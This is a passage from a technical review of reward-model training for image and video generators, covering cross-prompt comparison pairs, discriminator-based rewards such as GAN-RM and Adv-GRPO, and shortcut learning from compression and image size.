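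Differences between prompts can also weaken what the classifier learns within a prompt. If it sees only one feature, equal to the true reward, and nothing about the prompt, the four pictures give it contradictory evidence, because a feature value of 5 mostly loses and a value of 1 mostly wins. The best fit by binary cross-entropy has a slope of about 0.07, while Bradley-Terry training on the same comparisons finds a slope of 1. Both slopes are positive, so both models rank correctly, but random errors in a small dataset could much more easily hide the smaller slope. A classifier that also sees the prompt can learn separate offsets for bicycles and hands, which removes the conflict. Anyone who splits same-prompt pairs should therefore make sure that the backbone's features carry enough information about the prompt.

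### Cross-prompt pairs

Another remedy is to compare outputs from different prompts. If each of the four pictures is compared with the other three, the pictures of hands win 9% and 25% of their comparisons and the bicycles win 75% and 91%, so the classifier ranks all four correctly. These pairs also help Bradley-Terry models because they constrain the prompts' offsets relative to one another.

Sun and colleagues go further and prove that cross-prompt pairs improve the labels themselves. Their theorem compares two ways of choosing a pair at random: two outputs for the same prompt, or one output for each of two prompts. Under the following assumptions, the expected share of correct labels is at least as high for cross-prompt pairs:

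- The true rewards for every prompt follow a distribution of the same shape, symmetric with a single peak. Only its centre and width may differ between prompts.
- The prompts are independent draws from one population.
- An annotator's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two true rewards. It rises with the gap, but by less and less.

In the proof, differences between prompts' average rewards increase the typical gap between outputs, and a larger gap makes the better output easier to pick. Differences in the spread of rewards also increase the gap. If the rewards for two prompts have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the standard deviation of the gap is √2·σ₁ or √2·σ₂ within a prompt and √(σ₁² + σ₂²) between the prompts. The last value is never less than the average of the first two. One step of the proof assumes that the difference between two draws has the same distribution shape as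 a single draw. This is true of the normal distribution but not of symmetric, single-peaked distributions in general, so the proof covers fewer cases than the theorem claims.

Using cross-prompt pairs can save a worthwhile number of labels. If annotators have a skill of β = 1 and rewards within each prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 1, about 72.5% of same-prompt labels are correct. If the prompts' average rewards also vary with a variance of 1, 77.8% of cross-prompt labels are correct. By the rule of thumb for noisy labels, that increase in accuracy would save about a third of the labels.

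But pairs with very wide gaps teach a reward model little, even when the labels are correct. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, measure what a comparison contributes by its Fisher information, a standard statistical measure of how precisely data pin down a model's parameters. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, one comparison contributes

p(1 − p) · d dᵀ,

where p is the probability that the first output wins and d is the difference between the two outputs' features. A large difference in features increases the second factor, but a lopsided contest shrinks the first. If the only feature is the reward itself, a gap of 1 contributes 0.20, a gap of 2.4 contributes the maximum of 0.44, and a gap of 6 contributes only 0.09. So cross-prompt pairs help if they turn small gaps into moderate ones, and hurt if they turn moderate gaps into enormous ones. The survey *Inverse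 Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) likewise recommends spending labels on the comparisons that are most informative about rank, which is a different aim from collecting the largest number of correct labels.

### Whether people can compare across prompts

The theorem's third assumption is the most doubtful for images. It implies that an annotator finds a bicycle and a mountain landscape as easy to compare as two bicycles when the reward gap is the same. But the annotator has to judge how well each picture meets its own prompt and then compare the two judgements, and someone who likes mountains may just pick the landscape. In the example above, cross-prompt pairs have an advantage of only about five percentage points of accuracy, which a modest loss from these harder comparisons would eliminate.

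Some human evidence comes from research on video compression. *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons* (Zerman, Hulusic et al., 2018) used 60 compressed versions of five video sequences. Fifteen viewers compared clips with different content and chose the one with better quality in terms of compression artefacts. The researchers turned the comparisons into a score for each clip and checked the scores against ratings that viewers had given to the clips individually. With same-content comparisons only, the correlation was 0.925. Replacing some of these with a similar number of cross-content comparisons raised it to 0.979. The relation between scores and ratings also became more similar across the five sequences, as it should if cross-content comparisons put them on a common scale.

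Most pairs should still compare versions of the same content. Zerman, Valenzise and Smolic (2019), in *Analysing the Impact of Cross-Content Pairs on Pairwise Comparison Scaling*, drew random subsets from those human comparisons, and from a second set on volumetric (three-dimensional) video, to find the best mix for a fixed budget. Same-content pairs mattered more. In the first dataset, keeping the results equally stable took 100 additional cross-content pairs for about every 13 same-content pairs removed. The best mix contained about 15% cross-content pairs in the first dataset and 22% in the second, and they recommend roughly 20%.

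These viewers had an easier task than people who judge generated images, because they looked for one kind of defect and an undistorted original defined perfect quality. The studies also estimated a separate score for every clip, whereas a reward model applies what it learns from one output to similar ones, so the best proportion of cross-content pairs may well differ. Still, the results suggest that people can make some comparisons across content, and that anyone trying cross-prompt pairs should start with a minority of them.

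### The 12,000-run comparison

Sun and colleagues tested both ideas, the classifier and cross-prompt pairs, in more than 12,000 training runs. They generated answers with six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, LLaMA3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from two public datasets, one about helpful answers and one about harmless ones, each with more than 40,000 training prompts. The reward models were small networks or decision trees that took as input fixed features computed by Gemma 2B from each prompt and answer. Because the features were fixed, a run took less than half an hour of processor time.

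An existing reward model, the "golden" model, supplied the true reward r for each answer, and a simulated annotator picked the better of two answers with probability σ(β·|r₁ − r₂|). The researchers varied β from 0.5 to 10, which lowered the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%, and varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000. They trained three reward models on each set of labels: a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and a decision-tree classifier built with the LightGBM library. Each reward model then chose the best of 500 answers to every test prompt, and the golden model scored the choice.

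With 40,000 comparisons and β = 1, the classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model. They still did better with fewer comparisons, and they improved more steadily as the number grew. Label noise had more effect on which method did better. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but it lost more performance than the classifiers as that share rose. The classifiers also generally did better on two further text datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, though the same golden model labelled both these and the helpfulness data.

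Human image labels, such as ImageReward's, are on the noisy side of this range, so a classifier would be the better choice for them if the text results carry over to images.

The classifiers' lead is somewhat surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. With unlimited data and ideal training, a model that assumes the right formula should be hard to beat, so the result probably reflects how the models behave on limited, noisy data. Binary cross-entropy ties every score to a fixed zero, which may reduce overfitting to wrong labels, but the experiments don't isolate this effect. Sun and colleagues also used one default configuration for each type of model and expect tuning to improve the results, so a better-tuned Bradley-Terry model might close some of the gap. Choosing from 500 answers is also an extreme test because it depends on the accuracy of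 the very highest scores, and image developers usually choose from far fewer.

Cross-prompt pairs beat same-prompt pairs in the standard setting for all three types of reward model. To find out why, the researchers built two artificial datasets from ten answers per prompt. In the first, each same-prompt pair consisted of the two middle-ranked answers. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve selection, and switching to cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. In the second, each same-prompt pair consisted of the best and worst answers, and switching to cross-prompt pairs brought little benefit but no clear harm. Random same-prompt pairs had reward gaps about as small as the middle-ranked pairs, which explains why cross-prompt pairs helped in the standard setting. *HPSv3++* also widens the gaps by choosing the best and worst outputs, without comparisons across prompts.

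The simulation can't show whether people could compare answers to different prompts. The golden model scores every answer, so the simulated annotator can compare a recipe with a poem as easily as it compares two recipes. And if the golden model was trained on same-prompt pairs, as most reward models are, human judgements never determined how its scores for one prompt relate to its scores for another, so some of the cross-prompt labels would reflect arbitrary differences.

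Shen and colleagues also studied cross-prompt pairs in *Reviving The Classics*, which compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label next, using three language models and the same two main datasets. Allowing cross-prompt pairs made every rule more efficient, especially the rule that picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict with the current model. The best rules overall chose batches of pairs with high Fisher information. These results support the earlier finding about cross-prompt pairs, but they come from the same group and again rely on text and simulated annotators. All the reward models used the Bradley-Terry loss, so the paper adds no evidence about the classifier. Tests of binary cross-entropy on video reward models are more relevant to that question.

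The 12,000 runs also did not test the classifier's most useful property for someone with few labels, which is that it can learn from an output nobody has compared with anything. Both methods received the same comparisons, so the classifier could save annotation work only by performing better with them. Training on single outputs could save more. The label can be a person's pass or fail verdict, or the fact that an image comes from a target set rather than from the generator.

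## Training on a few hundred target images or videos

A developer can also train a reward model without asking anyone to judge the generator's outputs. The developer collects a target set of a few hundred images or videos that show the kind of output they want, then trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish the targets from the generator's outputs. Outputs that the discriminator classifies as targets get a high reward. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called GAN-RM on this idea in *Fake it till You Make it*. The name comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other.

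### The GAN-RM procedure

For images, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose N target images. Liu, Zhan and colleagues took 500 from JourneyDB, a public collection of Midjourney pictures.
2. Generate N ordinary outputs, each from a different prompt. The prompts also came from JourneyDB.
3. Label the targets 1 and the outputs 0, and train a small head on image features from CLIP with binary cross-entropy.
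4. Score a new batch of outputs with this first version, add the M highest-scoring and M low-scoring ones to the training data, and train again.
5. Generate K outputs for each of many prompts (ten per prompt in the image experiments) and score them all.
6. Deliver the highest-scoring output for each prompt, fine-tune the generator on it, or pair it with the lowest-scoring one for DPO.
7. Return to step 2 with the fine-tuned generator and the same targets.

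CLIP stays frozen in step 3 and turns each picture into 50 vectors of 768 numbers, one for the whole picture and 49 for its patches. The head joins the first vector to the average of all 50, giving 1,536 numbers, and passes them through layers with about 7 million weights in total, which is a lot for 1,000 pictures. Even a single linear layer on 1,536 numbers can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels, so high accuracy on the training pictures doesn't mean the head has learned anything useful. A builder needs to keep some targets and outputs out of training for testing.

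Step 4, which the paper calls rank-based bootstrapping, gives the low-scoring outputs a label of 0. The output at rank r among the high-scoring ones gets the soft label

y = e^(−αr).

If α is 0.1, the labels are 0.90 at rank 1, 0.50 at rank 7 and 0.14 at rank 20. An output at rank 20 therefore counts mostly as a negative, even though it is among the best of its batch. The paper gives no values for α or M, so a builder has to tune both. The labels come from GAN-RM's own scores, so they add no information about what people like. Training on these labels exposes the head to more of the generator's range, but it may reinforce the head's early mistakes.

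Step 4, bootstrapping, helped only a little, so a first attempt can reasonably leave it out. Liu, Zhan and colleagues used different versions of GAN-RM to pick the best of ten outputs from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then scored the picks with ImageReward. The mean score was −0.040 for ordinary outputs, 0.048 for picks made without bootstrapping, 0.067 with several checkpoints from one training run averaged, and 0.071 with bootstrapping.

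Generating images takes most of the time. The DPO experiments used 20,000 pairs, each made from the best and worst of ten outputs, so they needed about 200,000 images. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, sampling took 24 hours on four GPUs and training took two hours. For the larger SDXL, sampling took 32 hours and training took four hours, both on faster GPUs.

### What the discriminator learns

Write t(x) for the density of the target set at image x, roughly how common such images are among the targets, and g(x) for the same quantity among the generator's outputs. If D(x) is the predicted probability that x is a target, and the two classes are equally large, the expected loss at x is proportional to

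−t(x) log D(x) − g(x) log(1 − D(x)).

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives t(x)/D(x) = g(x)/(1 − D(x)), and hence

D(x) = t(x) / (t(x) + g(x)).

The logit of this probability is

s(x) = log(D(x) / (1 − D(x))) = log(t(x) / g(x)).

The ideal reward is therefore the logarithm of a density ratio. The formula for D(x) is a standard result about GANs, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) derives it in the same way. Statisticians also train classifiers to estimate density ratios. According to *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016), this is the most popular approach because it avoids estimating either density. The method also works on partly denoised images. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains such a classifier on them, with the noise level as an extra input.

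Suppose that 30% of the targets and 10% of the outputs have warm evening light, and that the discriminator can detect nothing else. For an image with this light, D = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, and the logit is log 3 = 1.10. For an image without it, D = 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9) = 0.44, and the logit is −0.25. Evening light raises the reward because it is three times as common among the targets as among the outputs. If it were equally common in both, it would not affect the reward, however much people liked it. The same applies to subject matter. If portraits made up 10% of the targets and 20% of the outputs, being a portrait would by itself give an image a logit of −0.69.

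The target and output classes don't have to be the same size. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) shows that unequal classes add the logarithm of the ratio of targets to outputs to every logit. With 500 targets and 5,000 outputs, every logit falls by 2.30, so the ranking stays the same. Outputs need no labelling, so a builder can use more outputs than targets to represent the generator's distribution more accurately.

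### How the targets stand in for human preference

If a developer trains the generator to raise this logit, with β times the KL divergence from the original generator as a penalty, the ideal result has the form that also underlies DPO: the original density multiplied by e^(s/β). Substituting the log ratio gives

p(x) ∝ g(x) · (t(x) / g(x))^(1/β) = g(x)^(1 − 1/β) · t(x)^(1/β).

At β = 1 the generator's own density cancels, leaving p(x) = t(x), so the best possible generator reproduces the target distribution. Evening light would rise from 10% of outputs to 30% and stop there. It would rise only to 18% with β = 2, overshoot to 62% with β = 0.5, and appear in every image without any penalty.

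Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding results in *Direct Discriminative Optimization* for a method without a separate discriminator. They write the discriminator's logit as the log ratio between the generator being trained and its original version, much as DPO does with the reward. Training this discriminator to tell real data from the original generator's outputs therefore trains the generator. The optimal generator matches the data distribution, but it too overshoots if β is below 1.

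Human preference enters these formulas only through the choice of targets, and an ideal discriminator rewards the targets' flaws as much as their merits. If half the targets have an overexposed sky and few of the outputs do, the discriminator rewards overexposed skies.

The published GAN-RM score is the probability D, not the logit. Both rank outputs identically, so the choice between them matters only in reinforcement learning. The raw logit is the better reward there, because using D with a KL penalty and β = 1 would raise the share of evening light in the example only from 10% to 13%.

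GAN-RM also takes only the image as input, without the prompt. In the bicycle example, if evening light is common among the targets, the blue bicycle scores higher than the red one, and being the wrong colour doesn't lower its score. Training on these scores only changes how often the generator makes each of the images it could already make for that prompt, so its output still depends on the prompt. But the training favours images that look most like the targets, whether or not they follow the instructions.

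### Results against a million human labels

Liu, Zhan and colleagues compared GAN-RM with Diffusion-DPO, which applies DPO directly to the comparisons in Pick-a-Pic (they count a million, others 851,000). The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. FID measures the distance between the features of two sets of images, and lower is better. CLIPScore measures how well an image fits its prompt, and the other three columns give average reward-model scores.

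| Generator | Method | FID | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | Original | 72.06 | −0.040 | 19.46 | 0.277 | 0.698 |
| SD 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 68.15 | 0.180 | 19.87 | 0.281 | 0.709 |
| SD 1.5 | GAN-RM, best of 10 | 68.51 | 0.072 | 19.65 | 0.282 | 0.703 |
| SD 1.5 | GAN-RM, fine-tuning on selected outputs | 64.98 | 0.217 | 19.98 | 0.284 | 0.720 |
| SD 1.5 | GAN-RM, DPO, round 1 | 66.20 | 0.099 | 19.63 | 0.279 | 0.693 |
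| SD 1.5 | GAN-RM, DPO, round 3 | 63.61 | 0.240 | 20.03 | 0.281 | 0.710 |
| SDXL | Original | 62.83 | 0.790 | 21.24 | 0.293 | 0.744 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 63.24 | 1.033 | 21.63 | 0.301 | 0.765 |
| SDXL | GAN-RM, best of 10 | 62.05 | 0.890 | 21.31 | 0.297 | 0.753 |
| SDXL | GAN-RM, fine-tuning on selected outputs | 61.74 | 0.915 | 21.28 | 0.297 | 0.756 |
| SDXL | GAN-RM, DPO, round 3 | 61.95 | 0.893 | 21.31 | 0.296 | 0.753 |

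On Stable Diffusion 1.5, three rounds of DPO with GAN-RM match Diffusion-DPO on HPS and beat it on every other metric, though only slightly on CLIPScore. The lead on PickScore is more impressive because PickScore and Diffusion-DPO were both trained on Pick-a-Pic, which should favour Diffusion-DPO.

GAN-RM's DPO figures in the paper's main comparison come from the third round, though this isn't stated there. After one round, GAN-RM was behind Diffusion-DPO on every metric except FID. Later rounds use fresh outputs from the improved generator, whereas Diffusion-DPO trains once on a fixed set of pairs. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, refreshing the pairs helped DPO even when the reward model stayed the same, so GAN-RM's lead may come as much from the refreshed pairs as from its scores. A fairer test would compare it with three rounds of DPO on pairs labelled by PickScore.

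Liu, Zhan and colleagues measured FID against JourneyDB, the source of their targets. A lower FID therefore shows that the outputs moved towards JourneyDB, which is what the discriminator rewards, but doesn't establish that people like them more. In the SDXL rows, for example, Diffusion-DPO made FID slightly worse while improving all the other measures.

On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO was ahead on all four of those measures. DPO with GAN-RM achieved 42% of Diffusion-DPO's gain on ImageReward and 18% of its gain on PickScore, and did no better than choosing the best of ten images from the original generator. This may be because SDXL started closer to the targets. As the generated and target distributions approach each other, their density ratio approaches one and the ideal logit shrinks towards zero for every image, so sampling noise has more influence on the ranking. GAN-RM may therefore be most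 useful for a generator that is clearly worse than its targets.

The number of candidates per prompt mattered more than the number of targets. After one round of DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID was 66.98 with 50 targets, 66.20 with 250 and 66.13 with 500. It was 71.67 with two candidates per prompt, hardly better than the original generator's 72.06, and 66.20 with ten. (Several of the main figures match the runs with 250 targets, not 500, but the two hardly differ.) More candidates probably helped by widening the gap between the best and worst outputs, as in HPSv3++. These tests used only FID, so they don't establish that 50 targets are enough to produce images people like.

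### What people preferred

Fourteen volunteers compared images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the DPO-trained version for 50 prompts. They preferred the DPO-trained version 74.4% of the time. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but the margin is large enough that an improvement is very likely.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the discriminator, because the volunteers saw no other method. The paper doesn't include the obvious baseline, fine-tuning directly on the 500 targets, and other work suggests that this baseline would have been strong. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 target images. Their method, Diffusion-DRO, raises the likelihood of the targets and lowers that of the generator's own outputs. According to ImageReward,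 the resulting model beat the original generator on 88.6% of Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, but it beat a copy fine-tuned directly on the same targets on only 57.8%.

Their user study had the same pattern. People preferred Diffusion-DRO to the original generator 75% of the time, almost exactly GAN-RM's figure. They preferred it 57% of the time to a generator fine-tuned on the targets and then trained with Diffusion-DPO. A method can therefore win about 75% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and still have a fairly small advantage over simpler uses of the same images.

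GAN-RM can still select among outputs, which direct fine-tuning can't do. Liu, Zhan and colleagues sorted ten outputs per prompt by GAN-RM score and found that average ImageReward, PickScore and HPS all rose with the rank. This is good evidence that the score contains some information about quality. But they report no pairwise accuracy on human comparisons. An average over many prompts can rise with rank even if the score orders individual pairs only slightly better than chance, so how often GAN-RM agrees with people remains unknown.

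### Video and safety

For video, the team trained GAN-RM on 500 clips from Artgrid, a stock-footage library, using features from the video network ViCLIP instead of CLIP. VideoCrafter2 generated three clips for each of 5,000 prompts, and the best and worst became a DPO pair. The score on VBench, a set of automatic video tests, rose from 80.44 to 81.38. FVD, the video counterpart of FID, improved from 1,022 to 983, but the paper reports that LPIPS got slightly worse. VideoDPO, an earlier method that builds its reward from many specialised vision models, reached 81.93 on VBench, so GAN-RM achieved about 63% of VideoDPO's gain with a much simpler reward, though no people judged the clips.

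The safety experiment used far more than a few hundred targets. The discriminator learned from 15,690 safe images and 15,690 unsafe prompts, and DPO then used 62,760 pairs. The measured probability of an inappropriate image fell from 42% to 18% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 51% to 17% for SDXL.

The images also matched their prompts less closely. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIPScore fell from 0.698 to 0.591, and FID rose from 110 to 118. Some of the drop in CLIPScore may be desirable, since a safe picture can't fully match a request for an unsafe one, but the paper doesn't report results for harmless prompts separately. A discriminator that ignores the prompt wouldn't prevent a similar drop on those. Choosing the safest-looking of ten images had smaller effects, lowering the probability of an inappropriate image only to 34% and CLIPScore to 0.659.

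### Choosing the targets

The source of the targets matters a great deal because they define what the generator moves towards. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this with a two-stage method. The first stage uses Diffusion-DRO to move the generator towards the targets, and the second runs DPO with each target as the preferred image and a damaged copy as the rejected one. With 512 professional photographs as targets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 7.33 on HPSv3, compared with 5.98 before training and 6.80 after Diffusion-DPO with 851,000 pairs. The first stage alone scored 6.83 and the second alone 6.11, so most of the gain came from moving the generator's whole distribution towards the targets.

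Replacing the photographs with AI-generated images from Pick-a-Pic raised the HPSv3 score further, to 7.85, and using popular images from the sharing site Civitai raised it to 8.67. These gains don't prove that photographs make worse targets, because reward models trained mostly on generated images may well give higher scores to images that look generated. The Pick-a-Pic targets also lowered DeQA, an automatic measure of technical image quality, from 3.70 to 3.68, while the photographs raised it to 3.96. A model trained on targets with artefacts probably learns to reproduce them.

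Photographs may be especially useful after reward hacking. When Chen and colleagues applied their method to a generator already trained with Flow-GRPO, all their automatic measures improved, and their sample images have more natural light and colour.

A few hundred good targets seem to be enough for a large improvement. Chen and colleagues found clear gains between 256 and 512 targets and little beyond that. *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project at Meta, got similar results with plain fine-tuning. When people compared its generator's images with SDXL's, they preferred Emu's 24.8% of the time before fine-tuning, 60.3% after training on only 100 pictures, and 67.0% with 2,000.

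Dai and colleagues describe in detail how they picked those 2,000. Automatic filters reduced billions of images to 200,000. Trained annotators cut these to 20,000, mainly by removing mediocre images, and specialists with a knowledge of photography then kept only the best tenth. The specialists looked at:

- composition, including balance and a clear view of the subject
- light that comes from an angle and gives balanced exposure
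- vibrant colours and strong contrast
- separation between a detailed subject and an uncluttered background
- whether the picture told a story, and whether the photographer could have done much better

These criteria describe one taste. They exclude monochrome pictures, for example, so a studio that wants muted images would need its own list. People also had to look at images at least 220,000 times, which is about the number of comparisons in HPDv3++, though a quick look at one image takes less time than a careful comparison.

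Human labels can also enter indirectly, through the reward models used to choose targets. Chen and colleagues used PickScore to choose their 512 photographs, and Wu, Ruan and colleagues used HPSv2 to choose their 500 images. This avoids collecting new labels, but the chosen targets reflect the preferences of the people whose labels trained the reward models.

The targets should also cover the subjects and styles that users will ask for. If all the targets are photographs, a generator may get a higher reward when it answers a request for a watercolour with a photograph. This isn't inevitable. The quality guidelines in *Emu* were written for photographs, and the fine-tuned model still beat SDXL on 81.7% of stylised prompts from one test set. But Emu was fine-tuned directly on images with captions, which GAN-RM doesn't use.

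A simple way to balance the subjects is to caption each target and use the captions as prompts for the negatives. Each portrait among the targets is then matched by a generated portrait, so being a portrait no longer raises or lowers the reward. Chen and colleagues tried this in their second stage in place of damaged copies. The results were about as good, with an HPSv3 score of 7.09, compared with 7.33 for damaged copies. They didn't train a separate discriminator, but the argument for matching subjects is at least as strong when training one.

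### Resolution, compression and other shortcuts

A discriminator can use any difference between the two sets, including ones that no viewer would notice. Detectors of AI-generated images are the same kind of classifier, and they have this problem. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset in which the real images are JPEG files and the generated ones are uncompressed PNG files. Detectors trained on it were nearly perfect on the generator they had learned from. But when the researchers saved the generated test images as high-quality JPEGs, the detectors classified them as real, and accuracy averaged 54% across generators.

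Compression might have erased the traces of generation, so a second test used uncompressed real photographs of faces. One detector classified 80% of them as real before compression, 95% after light compression, and 100% after heavy compression. Real photographs have no traces of generation to erase, so the detector must have learned to treat compression as a sign of a real image.

Image size caused similar errors. A detector trained on 128-pixel images from the generator BigGAN did well on most real images but made more mistakes on real images of about that size. All the detectors first resized their inputs to 224 pixels, but resizing leaves traces that depend on the original size. CLIP also resizes its inputs, and Liu, Zhan and colleagues don't describe matching the size or format of targets and outputs.

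A reward model that learns such a shortcut can't rank outputs usefully. All the outputs of one generator have the same size and format, so a discriminator that detects only compression would separate targets from outputs perfectly but give every output nearly the same low score, leaving best-of-ten selection to chance. Whether and why scores vary among outputs for the same prompt therefore matters more than high accuracy. GAN-RM's discriminator must have learned more than compression or size, since picking at random wouldn't have raised ImageReward scores.

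The best remedy is to remove differences in compression, size and subject between the real and generated images before training. Grommelt and colleagues kept only real images with a JPEG quality of 96 and a size close to the generator's, compressed the generated images to the same quality, and used equal numbers of real and generated images for each kind of subject. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet average accuracy across generators rose from 72% to 83%. They advise against relying on random compression of both sets, because the real images are then compressed twice and the generated ones only once.

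Some differences between the targets and the generator's outputs come from the generator's design. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture and use an autoencoder to turn it back into pixels. Dai and colleagues found that a common early autoencoder design loses fine detail in this step, especially in small objects. Every output then lacks detail that a photograph has, so selecting among outputs cannot restore it. A builder can put the targets through the same autoencoder before training, so that targets and outputs lack the same kind of detail.

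Several cheap tests can reveal a shortcut that remains:

- Save some outputs in the targets' format and size, and score them again. If the logit rises by 2 when outputs for the same prompt typically differ by 0.5, the discriminator is mostly measuring the file.
- Train a second classifier on tiny, blurred thumbnails. If it is almost as accurate as the first, the discriminator may be relying on colour and overall brightness.
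- Score the same subject as a photograph, a painting and a cartoon. A large gap between them is a problem unless the developer wants one style for every prompt.
- Split the targets in half, train a discriminator on each half, and let both rank the same outputs. If they disagree often, the targets are too few or too varied.
- Look at the best and worst of ten outputs for about 50 prompts. A person can often see within minutes whether the best ones are better or just warmer in colour.

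A discriminator that passes these tests can still become outdated once the generator starts training, because the generator stops producing the flaws the discriminator learned to detect. GAN-RM retrains its discriminator between rounds, while *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) updates its discriminator during reinforcement learning.

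## Updating the reward model while the generator trains

*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) treats the hacking of a fixed reward model as a case of Goodhart's law, where a measure can stop tracking what people wanted it to measure once it becomes a target. When Mao, Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, the average PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but people judged the image quality worse than before. Hong and colleagues say that combining several reward models only partly solves the problem.

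*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues) presents Adv-GRPO, a method that keeps training the reward model on the generator's latest outputs.

### The Adv-GRPO loop

Adv-GRPO needs a set of target images and repeats three steps:

1. Generate 16 images for each prompt and score them with the current reward model.
2. Turn the scores into GRPO advantages and update the generator.
3. Train the reward model to separate the target images from the current outputs.

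Step 3 uses binary cross-entropy, with targets labelled 1 and outputs labelled 0. GAN-RM uses the same loss and labels but retrains only between rounds. In the earlier example, 30% of the targets and 10% of the outputs have evening light. With a fixed discriminator and no KL penalty, training would eventually put evening light in every image. With an updated discriminator, the reward for evening light disappears once 30% of the outputs have it. If the share overshoots to 50%, the ideal logit becomes log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 with evening light and log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 without it, so images without evening light now get the higher reward. Updating therefore partly replaces a KL penalty, but it keeps the generator near the targets instead of near its original version.

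Real training won't settle this neatly, because GRPO amplifies random errors in the scores once the real differences have almost vanished.

### Starting from PickScore

In the first version of Adv-GRPO, the reward model starts as PickScore, and step 3 runs only when the current outputs score higher on average than the targets. Mao and colleagues treat this as a sign of possible reward hacking. They made eight targets per prompt with Qwen-Image, a stronger generator than SD3. Because the targets and outputs share prompts, PickScore's prompt offsets cancel out and can't affect whether step 3 runs.

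The trigger can fire without reward hacking. Mao and colleagues observed that existing reward models give low scores to many high-quality reference images, so the condition can be true before any training. They report in their appendix that the generated images scored above the targets throughout training. If that includes the PickScore run, the trigger was active for that whole run.

The updates change only the last two layers of PickScore's image network, with a learning rate 60 times lower than the generator's. This version therefore keeps much of what PickScore learned from human choices and uses the targets only to correct it.

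### A small head on frozen features

The second version does without a preference model. Its backbone is DINOv2, a vision network that learned its features from images without labels. DINOv2 stays frozen, and a small head h turns its features into scores. The head scores the feature vector for the whole image and the vectors for a random selection of patches, and the reward is

R(x) = 0.7 · h(whole image) + 0.3 · (mean of h over the selected patches).

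The whole-image score reflects content and structure, while the patch scores reflect texture and detail. Mao and colleagues train the head with a hinge loss, which for the whole-image features is

loss = mean over targets of max(0, 1 − h) + mean over outputs of max(0, 1 + h).

The head's loss penalizes targets that score below 1 and outputs that score above −1. The penalty is the distance from the threshold, so a target that scores 0.4 adds 0.6 to the loss, and an output that scores −0.2 adds 0.8. The same loss applies to the patches, and the two losses are also weighted 7 to 3. The head gets ten updates for each update of the generator.

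Under the hinge loss, the ideal score is 1 wherever targets are more common than outputs and −1 wherever they are less common, however large the difference. The score therefore doesn't estimate the log density ratio from the previous section. A perfect head would give many outputs exactly the same score, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. A small head on frozen features can't fit the data that closely, which probably helps here. A builder who wants the density ratio can get it from binary cross-entropy.

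The choice of backbone also determines what the reward can correct. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) prove this for an ideal discriminator on frozen features in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*. Training with its logit and the right KL penalty makes the smallest change to the generator that matches the targets' distribution of features. Anything the features don't capture stays as it was. Their discriminator is a single linear layer that they train once, on outputs of the original generator. It still lowered the FID of the image generator SiT from 9.38 to 2.62 without guidance. A discriminator can therefore be safe to use without continual updating, at least when a KL penalty keeps the generator close to the outputs that the discriminator has seen.

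### Human comparisons

Twelve expert raters compared images for 100 prompts in each setting. The main results were as follows.

| Reward in Adv-GRPO | Compared with | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, updated | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | 70.0% on image quality |
| PickScore, updated | SD3 | 72.6% on aesthetics |
| DINO head | SD3 | 72.4% on aesthetics |
| DINO head | Flow-GRPO with fixed DINO similarity | 66.3% on quality, 75.2% on aesthetics |
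| DINO head | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | 93.5% on quality |
| DINO head | SD3 fine-tuned on the targets | Over 70% on both |

Each pair of images received 12 votes, judging by the main text, or three, according to the appendix. Either way, there were only 100 prompts, so a 70% win rate could be off by about nine percentage points, which would still leave it clearly above 50%.

The updated PickScore version reached an average PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82, but its images were better. The updates therefore probably steered the generator away from some of the flaws that PickScore misses. They didn't remove PickScore's bias, though. Compared with the original SD3, this version gained in aesthetics but lost in image quality.

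With the DINO head, SD3 improved on everything the raters judged. Its score on GenEval, a test of whether the right objects appear, rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and the accuracy of text in its images rose from 0.59 to 0.69. PickScore hardly changed, at 21.90.

Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty reached a PickScore of only 21.84, so the penalty prevented most of the gain. Mao and colleagues say a weaker penalty wouldn't prevent reward hacking. But they report scores for only one setting, so a better-tuned penalty might have done better. *GARDO* (2025) tries to avoid this trade-off by periodically updating the reference model in the penalty.

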